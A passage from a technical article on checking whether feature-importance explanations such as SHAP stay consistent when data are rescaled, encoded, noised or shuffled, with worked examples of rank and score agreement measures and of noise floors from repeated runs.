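The gap is small where data are plentiful. In Galili and Meilijson's simplest case, a feature with evenly spread values and one true cut-off, the midpoint rule misclassified roughly 4 percent of new cases with ten observations to set the split and 0.4 percent with 100. An analyst can therefore predict more than rough agreement. For a single tree, any held-out cases whose scores change should have a value close to a cut-off or share a spliced row with such a value.

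A change of unit preserves the midpoints between values, so a random forest retrained with the same seed should in theory match the original exactly, but in practice it may not. Pinheiro and colleagues fixed their seeds, yet a forest that classified glass samples went from 75.4 to 78.5 percent accuracy when they rescaled each feature by its median and interquartile range. The difference is two more correct answers out of 65. Rounding is a plausible cause, since a tiny numerical error can decide between two splits that would otherwise tie. For forests, a near match is therefore a safer prediction than an exact one.

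All these results depend on training as well as on SHAP. In *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) prove that the version of SHAP that fills in missing values from similar cases also gives the same scores after a smooth, reversible transformation of each feature, if the model changes to compensate. They add that a model refitted to the transformed data generally won't compensate in this way. Models fitted by least squares and tree models are more likely to.

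### Scores to map back before comparing

Principal component analysis replaces the original columns with weighted combinations of them, called components, ordered by how much of the data's variance each one captures. Analysts often keep the first few and drop the rest. No component is a single original feature, such as age or income, so a ranking of components cannot agree or disagree with a ranking of features.

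With a linear model the translation is exact. Let $\mu$ hold the column averages and let each column of $V$ hold the weights, or loadings, of one component. The components are $z = V^\top(x - \mu)$, and a model with weights $\gamma$ on them predicts

$$c + \gamma^\top z = c + \gamma^\top V^\top (x-\mu) = c + (V\gamma)^\top(x-\mu)$$

The weights on the original features are therefore $V\gamma$, the formula that *Sufficient principal component regression for pattern discovery in transcriptomic data* (2021) uses for gene data. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) estimates Singapore's current GDP growth before the official figures appear. After every refit, it maps its coefficients back to the original features in this way before identifying which predictors matter.

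If the analyst keeps every component and fits by least squares, the mapped scores should match the originals, because the components can produce the same predictions as the features. Dropping components changes the model. When the bank's two features are standardised, the first component is their sum divided by $\sqrt{2}$. A regression on that component alone predicts every applicant's score to within a third of a point. Mapped back to the original features, its weights are about 1.85 for age and 1.09 for income, and the global SHAP scores are 18.5 for age and 19.6 for income, compared with 20 and 18 in the original model. The order reverses even though the mapping is correct, because a model with one component has to give both features the same weight per standard deviation.

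Computing SHAP values for the components and then dividing them among the original features in proportion to the loadings can give wrong attributions. Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization*, warn that such back-projection is only approximate, because the dropped components contained some information. A more serious problem is that the split ignores the applicant's own feature values. For a new applicant of exactly average age whose income is two standard deviations above average, the one-component model predicts a score 41.3 points above average. The two loadings are equal, so the split gives age and income 20.7 each, but age should get a SHAP value of zero because this applicant's age is average.

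The safer method is to explain the composed model, which includes the component step, and this is the only exact method for nonlinear models. SHAP then splices rows in the original columns. Nguyen and colleagues do this in a neural network by using the component loadings as the weights of its first layer. While that layer stays frozen, the network is equivalent to one trained on the components. Their standard procedure later unfreezes the layer, after which the comparison involves a different model.

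One-hot columns also have to be mapped back to the feature they came from. Suppose half the bank's applicants own their homes and half rent, and the model adds 6 points for the "own" column and 4 for the "rent" column. Owners then score 2 points more than renters.

| | "Own" column | "Rent" column | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Renter | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| Mean absolute value | 3 | 2 | 1 |

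Adding the signed values for each applicant and then taking absolute values gives housing a global score of 1, the same score a single housing column would receive. Taking absolute values first gives 5. Hwang and colleagues likewise sum the weights of the separate race columns to estimate the total effect of race.

The signed sum is exact here because the model adds its columns, but it can fail when columns interact. For example, a bank might give 6 points to homeowners with a guarantor, using a model that checks that guarantor is 1, own is 1 and rent is 0. Suppose the applicant is a homeowner with a guarantor, and the background is one renter without a guarantor. If housing is a single feature, both features must change to earn the points, so each gets 3. If the three columns are separate, all three must change, so each gets 2. Housing then totals 4 and the guarantor gets 2, so housing ranks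 first instead of tying with the guarantor.

Amoukou and colleagues prove that the right value for a categorical feature comes from revealing all its columns together, as one player. In their simulations, adding up the columns' separate values often gave a total with the wrong sign, and the scores of the numerical features shifted as well. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* mentions the Owen value, a relative of the Shapley value that accounts for such groups.

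Software can handle some of this conversion. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Python library that converts explanations from the columns a model uses back to ones people can read. In its house-price example, an estate agent without the conversion would see a median income of 1.23 and separate columns for "inland" and "near bay". The converted explanation shows an income of $34,231 and one entry for proximity to the ocean. An analyst who uses such a tool for a comparison still has to find out whether it adds the importances of the encoded columns or groups the columns.

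### Scores that should change

Some transformations remove information, and a correct explanation of the retrained model has to reflect the loss. Added noise is the easiest case to work out. Let an outcome depend on two independent, normally distributed features:

$$Y = \beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2 + \varepsilon$$

Suppose a feature's weight times its standard deviation is 1.0 for the first feature and 0.8 for the second. If both features are normally distributed, each one's mean absolute SHAP value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ (about 0.8) times this product, so ranking the features by the product gives the same order as ranking them by mean absolute SHAP value.

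Suppose someone anonymises the data by replacing $X_1$ with $W = X_1 + U$, where $U$ is independent noise with the same variance as $X_1$. *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025) describes reliability as the share of a variable's variation that comes from the true signal. The reliability $\lambda$ of $W$ is therefore one half.

Retraining has two effects. The weight shrinks from $\beta_1$ to $\lambda\beta_1$, the standard bias towards zero that *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) describes for a predictor measured with noise. But the noisy column is more spread out than the original, and its standard deviation grows from $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. Together they give

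$$\lambda\beta_1 \cdot \frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt{\lambda}} = \sqrt{\lambda}\,\beta_1\sigma_1 = \sqrt{0.5}\times 1.0 \approx 0.71$$

The first feature falls from 1.0 to 0.71 and the second stays at 0.8. In mean absolute SHAP values, the first falls from 0.80 to 0.56 and the second stays at 0.64. The ranking reverses, as it should, and if the two rankings had agreed, the analyst would have had to look for a mistake.

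The formula also shows that the order reverses once $\sqrt{\lambda}$ drops below 0.8, which happens when the noise's standard deviation exceeds three quarters of the feature's. A data owner can calculate this threshold before releasing any data.

In a fixed-model comparison, the same noise should make the feature look more important. The original model keeps the weight $\beta_1$ but receives a more widely spread column, so the product rises to $1/\sqrt{0.5}$, or 1.41. This increase and the decrease in the other design are both correct.

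The retrained result extends to other transformations. With independent features and a linear model, the refitted weight times the new standard deviation equals the original weight times the original standard deviation, multiplied by the correlation between the original and transformed columns (ignoring its sign). Adding noise gives a correlation of $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Splitting a normal feature into two bands at its median gives a correlation of about 0.80, so the first feature would fall from 1.0 to 0.80 on this scale. Its mean absolute SHAP value would not change, because everyone in a band gets the same SHAP value, and the size of that value equals the original average. The same cancellation kept the bank's score for age at 20. The written prediction therefore has to specify the summary used to measure importance as well as the transformation.

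Correlated features make the direction of change harder to predict. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) replaces the single reliability ratio with a matrix when there are many features. *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* (2020) cautions that noise in one predictor also biases the weights on others measured without error, and that it is a mistake to believe noise only shrinks weights. If the two features in the example had unit variance and a correlation of 0.5, the same noise would lower the first weight from 1.0 to 0.61 and raise the second from 0.8 to 1.09, even though the second column was unchanged. The second weight would rise because it would capture part of the signal that the noise had hidden in the first feature.

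For trees, neural networks and complicated anonymisation rules, there may be no usable formula for the expected agreement. An analyst can instead run a simulation by generating an outcome from the real features with a known rule, transforming the data, retraining the model and recording how far the importance scores move. Imputation should be simulated too, because its effect depends on why the values are missing.

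### Scores that should lose their pattern

Shuffling the outcome column breaks its link with the features but leaves the features intact. A model trained on the shuffled data has no real pattern to learn, so its importance scores should have no systematic relation to the original ones. A method that ranked features alphabetically would fail this test because its ranking would be the same before and after shuffling.

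The scores need not fall to zero after a shuffle. In a linear regression with $n$ rows and independent features, each refitted weight times its feature's standard deviation scatters around zero with a spread of about $\sigma_Y/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. With 400 rows, this spread is about a twentieth of $\sigma_Y$. Taking absolute values turns the scatter into small positive scores of similar size, whose order varies between shuffles. With only three features, about one shuffle in six will reproduce the original order by chance, so the analyst has to shuffle many times.

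Adebayo and colleagues introduced this comparison for image explanations in 2018 as the data randomisation test. They argued by analogy that if diagnoses were assigned to CT scans at random, an explanation that stayed the same could not have been about the relationship between scan and diagnosis. They permuted the training labels for images of handwritten digits and of clothing, then trained networks until they matched more than 95 percent of the permuted labels. The networks could do this only by memorising, and they did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then generated explanations for the same test images from networks trained on the true labels and networks trained on the permuted ones.

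Raw gradients changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit. With integrated gradients and gradient multiplied by input, many signs changed but the digit's shape remained visible, and the team warned that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

Each pixel's score is its value multiplied by its gradient, so blank pixels, which have a value of zero, always score zero. The digit therefore stands out against the background even when the gradients are random. Taking absolute values makes the problem worse by hiding the changes of sign.

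Most of the later criticism concerns the paper's companion test, which replaces a trained network's weights with random ones. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounded the results. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, a map for an untrained network may reasonably highlight it too. They built tasks with known right answers. In one, a photograph of an espresso appeared beside one of a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The untrained network's maps covered both halves, while the trained network's maps covered the espresso. This held for both guided backpropagation and plain gradients, so these tasks gave no reason to reject either method.

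Their objection seems to apply to shuffled labels as well. A network that memorises random labels for digits still has to tell the images apart by their ink. A map that highlights the ink may therefore be accurate, and if so, it stays the same because of the task. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) argues more generally that nothing guarantees that randomisation disrupts a model enough to change the correct explanation.

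Tables have a similar problem. A column with many distinct values gives a tree more places to split, and so more chances to fit noise. It can repeatedly top the MDI ranking for shuffled labels. If it also topped the original ranking, the agreement would persist across shuffles because the column has many distinct values. Comparing the original scores with the average over many shuffles makes such a column easy to spot.

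The amount an explanation changes is also a poor measure of its quality. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that noise in an explanation lowers its similarity score after randomisation, and recommends using the score only to decide whether randomisation had an effect. If the score were used to rank explainers, one that returned random numbers would come first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats both tests as necessary but not sufficient. The review of explanation metrics in *Unifying VXAI* (2025) includes a milder variant that randomises only some of the labels.

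### Predictions by transformation

These predictions are for retrained comparisons unless the table says otherwise.

| Transformation and model | Expected result | Required mapping |
|---|---|---|
| New unit or zero point, least squares | SHAP values match exactly | None, but raw weights are not comparable |
| New unit or zero point, ridge, lasso or neural network | Scores can change unless the pipeline standardises the features | None |
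| Increasing transformation, single tree | Exact match on training rows, with possible changes near cut-offs on new rows | None |
| New unit or zero point, random forest with the same seed | Near match | None |
| Nonlinear transformation, linear regression | Scores can change | None |
| All principal components, least squares | SHAP values match exactly | Use the weights $V\gamma$ |
| Some components dropped, or a nonlinear model | Scores can change with the model | Explain the composed model in the original features |
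| One-hot encoding | Match if the model computes the same function | Treat the category's columns as one feature; signed sums per case suffice if the columns only add |
| Noise in one of several independent features, linear regression | That feature's score is multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and ranks may reverse | None |
| The same noise, fixed linear model | That feature's score is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ | None |
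| Two bands split at the median of an independent normal feature, linear regression | Weight times standard deviation falls by a fifth; mean absolute SHAP value stays the same | None |
| Shuffled outcomes | No systematic relation to the original ranking, apart from effects of column format | None; average over many shuffles |

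## Choosing a measure of agreement

With two sets of importance scores and a written prediction in hand, the analyst still needs a number that says how well the sets agree. The choice of number can decide the verdict. Take five features whose scores add up to 1 on each version of the data:

| Feature | Original score | Rank | Transformed score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.33 | 2 |
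| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.34 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 3 | 0.05 | 5 |
| D | 0.10 | 4 | 0.12 | 4 |
| E | 0.05 | 5 | 0.16 | 3 |

A and B still have the highest scores, though they have narrowly swapped places. Lower down, E's score has tripled and C's has fallen by two thirds. Common measures of agreement give values from 0.20 to 1.00 for these two columns, so an analyst who picks the measure after seeing the scores can report almost any level of agreement. The written prediction should therefore name the measure too.

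### Rank correlations

Spearman's correlation compares ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ features without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The differences here are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 2, their squares add up to 10, and $\rho = 1 - 60/120 = 0.50$. The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Spearman doesn't account for the size of the gaps between scores, so the near-tie between A and B counts as a full swap. It also squares the differences, so large changes in rank have a lot of influence. C and E contribute 8 of the total of 10, although they held only a fifth of the original importance. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) rejects Spearman partly because the bottom ranks can dominate it.

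Kendall's correlation looks at pairs of features. With $C$ pairs in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Four of the ten pairs change order (A and B, C and D, C and E, D and E), so $\tau = (6-4)/10 = 0.20$. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that $\tau$ is twice the share of agreeing pairs, minus one. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) interprets a $\tau$ of 0.8 as agreement on 80 percent of pairs, but without ties it means agreement on 90 percent.

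Kendall's tau counts a swap at the bottom of a ranking the same as a swap at the top. A weighted version gives more weight to pairs whose members are closer to first place. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this version to compare components of two language models. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on for successive ranks, the example scores 0.33.

Ties need care, because a lasso or a small tree often gives several features a score of exactly zero. Suppose both models drop C, D and E, and A and B swap places. Software that breaks ties by column order will list C, D and E identically both times and return a $\tau$ of 0.80, most of it unearned. Breaking the ties at random gives 0.50 on average. A third option, $\tau_b$, divides by the number of pairs that the rankings could actually order:

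$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{U_1 U_2}}$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ count the untied pairs in each ranking. Here that is $(6-1)/7$, or 0.71. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, recommend averaging over random orders when one ranking serves as the reference, and the $\tau_b$ approach when neither does. They found the same inflation in search results when software broke ties by document ID.

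### Overlap at the top

Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked features that the two lists have in common. If $S_{1:k}$ and $T_{1:k}$ are the two sets, then

$$A_k = \frac{|S_{1:k} \cap T_{1:k}|}{k}$$

In the example, $A_1 = 0$, $A_2 = 1.00$, $A_3 = 0.67$, $A_4 = 0.75$ and $A_5 = 1.00$. The measure ignores order within the top $k$ and everything below it, so the result depends strongly on the choice of $k$. Its chance level also rises with $k$, because two random orders share $k/n$ of their top $k$ features on average, or 0.60 for the top three of five. The example's $A_3$ of 0.67 is therefore barely above chance, while its $A_2$ is 1.00 against a chance level of 0.40.

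Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, avoids choosing a single $k$ by averaging the overlaps at every depth. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, developed it for ranked lists that are incomplete or share only some items, such as search results. The same property helps when the two versions of a dataset have slightly different columns, since Kendall needs both rankings to cover the same items. The formula is

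$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. It can be thought of as the probability that a reader working down the list continues past each item. Such a reader looks at $1/(1-p)$ items on average, which is ten for $p = 0.9$ and two for $p = 0.5$.

A table with five features ends at depth 5, so the analyst has to cut the sum there. Dividing by the total weight used restores a maximum of 1. For $p = 0.9$ the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.6561, and

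$$\frac{0 + 0.9(1) + 0.81(0.667) + 0.729(0.75) + 0.6561(1)}{4.0951} = \frac{2.643}{4.095} \approx 0.65$$

For $p = 0.5$ the same steps give 0.823/1.938, or 0.42. The value drops because the lists disagree at depth 1, which now carries just over half the weight. The result therefore depends mainly on a gap of 0.01 between A and B. If A's transformed score were 0.35 instead of 0.33, RBO would rise from 0.42 to 0.94.

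Giving more weight to the top ranks can raise the measured agreement. Here it raised Kendall's tau from 0.20 to 0.33, because most of the misordered pairs are at the bottom and A and B still outrank every other feature. RBO with $p = 0.5$ depends mostly on which feature comes first.

To interpret an RBO score, readers also need to know how the software treated ranks below the cutoff. Giles and colleagues define RBO as a sum that stops at depth $k$ without rescaling, so at depth 5 with $p = 0.9$ even identical lists would score only 0.41, and the example would score 0.26. Corsi and Urbano note that researchers typically report an extrapolated version, which assumes that the overlap at the last depth continues forever. This assumption is reasonable for the first page of search results but misleading for a complete list of features, because the overlap at the last depth is always 1. With extrapolation,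 the example scores 0.85, and a complete reversal of the five features scores 0.74.

### Partial credit for correlated features

Suppose C is an applicant's income and E is the average income in the applicant's neighbourhood, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. A retrained model may shift weight from one to the other and still predict much the same, but RBO treats them as unrelated. Giles and colleagues devised a correlation-corrected RBO to fix this. At each depth it pairs the features in one list with those in the other so as to make the total correlation as large as possible:

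$$A_d^{\mathrm{Cor}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\max_{P}\sum_{i,j=1}^{d} P_{ij}\,\bigl|\mathrm{Corr}(S_i, T_j)\bigr|$$

Here $S_i$ is the feature at rank $i$ in the first list, $T_j$ is the feature at rank $j$ in the second, and $P$ is a matrix of non-negative pairing weights whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Pairing a feature with itself scores 1. Because the weights can be fractions, a linear-programming solver can find the optimum without trying every one-to-one pairing. The paper presents the result as an upper bound on the score of the best one-to-one pairing, but the two are equal because a linear objective over such matrices always has a one-to-one pairing among its optimal solutions.

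If the other features are uncorrelated, only depths 3 and 4 change. At depth 3 the lists are A, B, C and B, A, E. A and B pair with themselves, C pairs with E, and the overlap rises from 2/3 to 2.9/3. At depth 4 it rises from 3/4 to 3.9/4. The correction raises RBO from 0.65 to 0.74 for $p = 0.9$ and from 0.42 to 0.48 for $p = 0.5$.

Whether E deserves that credit depends on who is using the comparison. An analyst looking for a useful set of predictors may not mind which of two near-duplicates ranks higher, but a regulator may care a great deal, because the bank has gone from judging people by their own income to judging them by where they live. The two are highly correlated across all applicants, but one model could approve a loan for someone with a good salary in a poor neighbourhood while the other refuses it.

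The correction can also dominate the score. If every pair of features has a correlation of at least 0.9, any two rankings score at least 0.9, even a ranking and its exact reverse. The formula takes absolute values, so strong negative correlations count as much as strong positive ones. It also needs a single set of correlations, which the transformation may have changed. Reporting the corrected score next to the uncorrected one shows how much of the agreement came from treating correlated features as substitutes.

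### Measures that use the scores

Cosine similarity treats each set of scores as a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(s,t) = \frac{\sum_i s_i t_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i t_i^2}}$$

In the example, cosine similarity is $0.2615/(0.534 \times 0.517)$, or 0.95. A and B supply nearly nine tenths of the numerator, so the changes in C and E have little effect. The swap at the top also has little effect, since raising A's transformed score to 0.35, which more than doubled RBO at $p = 0.5$, changes cosine similarity by only 0.005. Giles and colleagues value this stability when several features have nearly equal importance and their order is mostly due to chance.

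The drawback is that global importance scores are rarely negative, so their cosine is rarely low. A model that gave all five features the same score of 0.20 would have a cosine of 0.84 with the original. Subtracting each set's average score first turns cosine into Pearson's correlation, which is 0.81 for the example and can fall below zero. *Can we Agree?* (2023) instead gives important features extra weight, because models may order unimportant ones at random. This makes cosine even less sensitive to a change like E's.

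Cosine and Pearson both ignore overall scale, so halving every transformed score would change neither. It would change Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. Euclidean distance is 0.17 in the example, but it has no fixed maximum, so interpreting it requires a benchmark. *Differential Privacy for Anomaly Detection* (2024) compares a model trained with privacy noise to one trained without it, and reports both Euclidean and cosine distance between the SHAP values the two models give the same case.

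Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, combines scores and ranks. It comes from web search, where it rewards an engine for placing relevant pages near the top. For feature importance, the original scores $s$ serve as relevance and the transformed data supply the order:

$$\mathrm{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{n} s_{(r)}/\log_2(r+1)}{\sum_{r=1}^{n} s^{*}_{(r)}/\log_2(r+1)}$$

where $s_{(r)}$ is the original score of the feature that ranks $r$-th on the transformed data, and $s^{*}_{(r)}$ is the $r$-th largest original score. The transformed order is B, A, E, D, C, which gives 0.678 against a best possible 0.727, or 0.93. The result depends on which version is the reference. Swapping their roles gives 0.98.

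Mendelevitch and Lesh (2021), in *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data*, expect an nDCG close to 1 when synthetic data are good. This standard is not very demanding, since a random order in the example scores 0.81 on average. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, proved that under this logarithmic discount nDCG approaches 1 for any ranking method as the number of items grows, but that it can still consistently distinguish substantially different methods. nDCG is therefore better for comparing how closely two synthetic datasets preserve the ranking than for judging one dataset alone.

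The next table compares the example with a complete reversal, in which A to E score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40 on the transformed data.

| Measure | Example | Complete reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 overlap | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Cosine | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| nDCG | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Pearson | 0.81 | −0.91 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| RBO, $p = 0.9$, rescaled | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Spearman | 0.50 | −1.00 |
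| RBO, $p = 0.5$, rescaled | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Weighted Kendall | 0.33 | −1.00 |
| Kendall | 0.20 | −1.00 |

An nDCG of 0.65 is the worst possible result here, while a Spearman correlation of 0.65 would be moderately good, so readers can't interpret "0.65 agreement" without the measure's range. They also need results from repeated runs to know how much disagreement to expect from chance in training.

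### What practitioners count as disagreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several explainers to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explainers disagree. When asked what counts as disagreement, 21 cited a difference in which features ranked at the top, 19 a different direction of effect, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different order between particular features they cared about, such as salary and credit score. They typically looked at the top five to ten features.

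The team turned these answers into six metrics. To apply them to the example, suppose the scores are the sizes of one applicant's SHAP values, and all the values are positive except B's on the original data. B then counted against the applicant before the transformation and in the applicant's favour afterwards.

| Metric | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top $k$ in common | 1.00 |
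| Rank agreement | as above, and at the same rank | 0.00 |
| Sign agreement | share of the top $k$ in common with the same sign | 0.50 |
| Signed rank agreement | as above, and at the same rank | 0.00 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman over chosen features | 0.50 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of chosen pairs in the same order | 0.60 |

The first four rows use $k = 2$ and the last two use all five features. Written out, sign agreement is

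$$\frac{\bigl|\{\,j \in S_{1:k} \cap T_{1:k} : \mathrm{sign}(s_j) = \mathrm{sign}(t_j)\,\}\bigr|}{k}$$

Sign agreement ignores order and size, so a sign change in a tiny value counts as much as one in a large value if both are in the top $k$. Cosine similarity also responds to signs if the analyst keeps them. It falls from 0.95 to 0.21 when B's sign reverses.

Krishna and colleagues applied the metrics to pairs of explainers on several models, including a neural network trained on COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants. For that network, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Feature agreement and pairwise agreement tended to be slightly higher than the other metrics, partly because the team used $k = 5$. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.60.

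### From two explainers to two models

These metrics were designed to compare two explainers on one model. Some of the reasoning behind them no longer applies when the model is retrained, because the comparison then involves one explainer and two models.

Of the 25 data scientists, 24 said that raw values from different explainers are not directly comparable, since LIME's coefficients and SHAP values measure different things. The six metrics use those values only for ranks and signs. If SHAP explains both models, the objection mostly disappears, and cosine or Euclidean distance is reasonable as long as both models produce the same kind of output. SHAP values for a probability are on a different scale from those for its log-odds. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* prefers rank measures for tabular data, partly because they allow comparison across explainers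 and partly because users see features in order of importance. Only the second reason applies when both explanations use SHAP.

When two explainers disagree about one model, a user doesn't know which to believe, but explanations of two different models can disagree and both be right. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that if models make similar predictions by different internal mechanisms, their explanations should show the difference. High agreement can even mean that the explainer is missing real differences between the models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* found that LIME gave nearly identical explanations for models of different types, while SHAP still separated them, and warned against concluding from LIME that the models work alike.

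Two models may also predict different classes for the same person. If each explanation covers the class its own model predicted, income can have a plus sign in an approval and a minus sign in a refusal, even though its effect is the same in both models. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared only cases where both models predicted the same class. That excludes the people whose decision changed, who may be the ones an auditor most wants to examine. They can be included if the explanations cover the same output for both models, such as the probability of repayment.

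The same experiments tested how much the measure matters when only the model varies. The team trained 100 small neural networks on each of three tabular datasets, changing only the starting weights, and kept those within 5 percent of the best accuracy. They then used the same explainer on every pair of networks and compared the explanations. In nearly all cases, top-k measures gave very different results from Euclidean distance. Which showed more disagreement depended on the dataset and the explainer, so an analyst can't correct for the choice of measure by assuming one kind is always stricter.

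### Comparing distributions of SHAP values

All these measures need either a global score or the same person in both datasets. The Wasserstein distance compares the whole spread of a feature's SHAP values and needs no matching, which suits synthetic records. *Synthetic Data in Education* (2026) describes it as the minimum cost of turning one distribution into another. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) applies it to data columns, but the calculation is the same for SHAP values. For one feature and equal numbers of cases, the analyst sorts both sets of values and averages the gaps:

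$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_{(i)} - \phi'_{(i)}\bigr|$$

Suppose feature A's SHAP value is +0.40 for half the applicants and −0.40 for the other half on the original data, and +0.33 and −0.33, respectively, on the transformed data. These values match its global scores, and the distance between the two sets is 0.07, in the units of the model's output. The distance can also show changes hidden by averaging. For example, banding the ages of the bank's four applicants left the global score for age unchanged, but the distance between the two sets of SHAP values is 10.

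However, sorting discards the link between each value and its applicant. If the transformed model reversed A's effect for every applicant, so that each +0.40 became −0.33 and each −0.40 became +0.33, the distance would still be 0.07.

### Matching the measure to the use

Top-k overlap is the measure to use for shortlisting features, with $k$ set to the number of features that will be kept. A tutorial, *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, uses the top 20. If the analyst can work with a longer list, a better check is whether the top $m$ features on the original data all appear in the top $M$ on the transformed data, with $M$ larger than $m$. RBO suits a shortlist whose length is undecided, and the correlation correction is appropriate only if a substitute feature would do just as well. In the example, the original and transformed data share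 the same top two features but not the same top three.

The difference in each feature's score is a good starting point for comparing magnitudes, because five differences are easy to read and no summary would have shown that E tripled. When there are too many features to list, Pearson's correlation measures whether the pattern of scores held, and Euclidean distance measures how far the scores moved. Cosine similarity can stay high despite large differences, so it isn't enough on its own. The Wasserstein distance is worth adding if the spread across people matters.

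When explanations are used to justify individual decisions, the comparison should be made person by person, include signs, and set $k$ to the number of reasons each person will receive. If a refusal letter lists two reasons, the relevant figure is the share of applicants for whom both reasons and their directions stayed the same. An average sign agreement of 0.50 could mean that every applicant kept one of the two reasons, or that half kept both and the rest kept neither.

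## Measuring how much rankings vary when nothing has changed

An agreement score is hard to interpret until the analyst knows how well two runs on the same data agree. Suppose the bank retrains its model on unchanged records with a new random seed, and the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.85. The same correlation between original and banded data would then be no evidence that banding had an effect. The disagreement between such repeats is called the noise floor. Wang, Yang and Luo (2016), in *An experimental study of the intrinsic stability of random forest variable importance*, examined this disagreement in random forests by ranking the features repeatedly with the same data and settings.

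### Where the variation comes from

Rankings can differ between repeat runs for four reasons. Many explainers, including KernelSHAP and LIME, rely on random sampling. The background rows are often a random sample too. The training seed sets a neural network's starting weights, or the rows that each tree in a forest is trained on. Finally, the split between training and test data determines which rows the model learns from and which cases the analyst explains.

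If a pipeline lacks one of these sources of variation, varying it won't change the rankings. For example, XGBoost is deterministic when it uses all rows and columns for every tree. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 50 such models with different seeds and got 50 identical rankings. *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology* reports the same for its own data. An analyst who varied only the seed would record a noise floor of zero. But when Caraker and colleagues kept the seed and gave each model a different 80 percent of the rows, 45 pairs of features changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons between models.

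The same team tried to separate the other sources on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which make 435 pairs. They first explained one neural network 20 times with different background samples, then trained 20 networks:

| What changed between repeats | Pairs that changed order in over 10% of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Background sample of 200 rows | 4% |
| Background sample of 50 rows | 11% |
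| The trained network | 87% |

For XGBoost with subsampling, 23 percent of pairs were unstable when only the seed changed and 37 percent when the split changed as well. Caraker and colleagues attribute the difference to the rows being explained, but a new split also changes the training rows, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Either retraining or the explainer's own randomness can cause more of the variation in rankings. In their 2026 study, Hwang and colleagues gave the model and the explainer separate random seeds. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on two datasets with fewer than 1,000 people, while changing the explainer's seed caused more on two with about 45,000. On one of the large datasets, they kept a transformer model fixed and redrew the explainer's 100 background rows. The top-ranked feature differed in 43 percent of comparisons between runs.

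More background rows usually make rankings more stable, as *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found, but computing time rises in proportion. Replacing the sample with cluster averages takes less computation and makes repeats agree closely, but it slightly changes what is being measured. Hwang and colleagues found that the top three features then often differed from those obtained with the full training data as background.

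### A procedure, with invented numbers

The floor has to include every source of variation in the comparison it will be used to judge, except the transformation. For a fixed-model comparison, the two original runs used to measure the floor should differ in the explainer's seed and perhaps the background sample. For a retrained comparison, they should usually differ in all four sources.

1. Repeat the original analysis at least five times and compute the chosen agreement measure for every pair of runs.
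2. Repeat the transformed analysis as many times, with fresh seeds and splits, and compare each transformed run with each original run.
3. Shuffle the outcome column, train and explain several models on the result, and compare their rankings with the original ones. This gives the agreement to expect when there is no signal.
4. See where the observed agreement falls between the other two.

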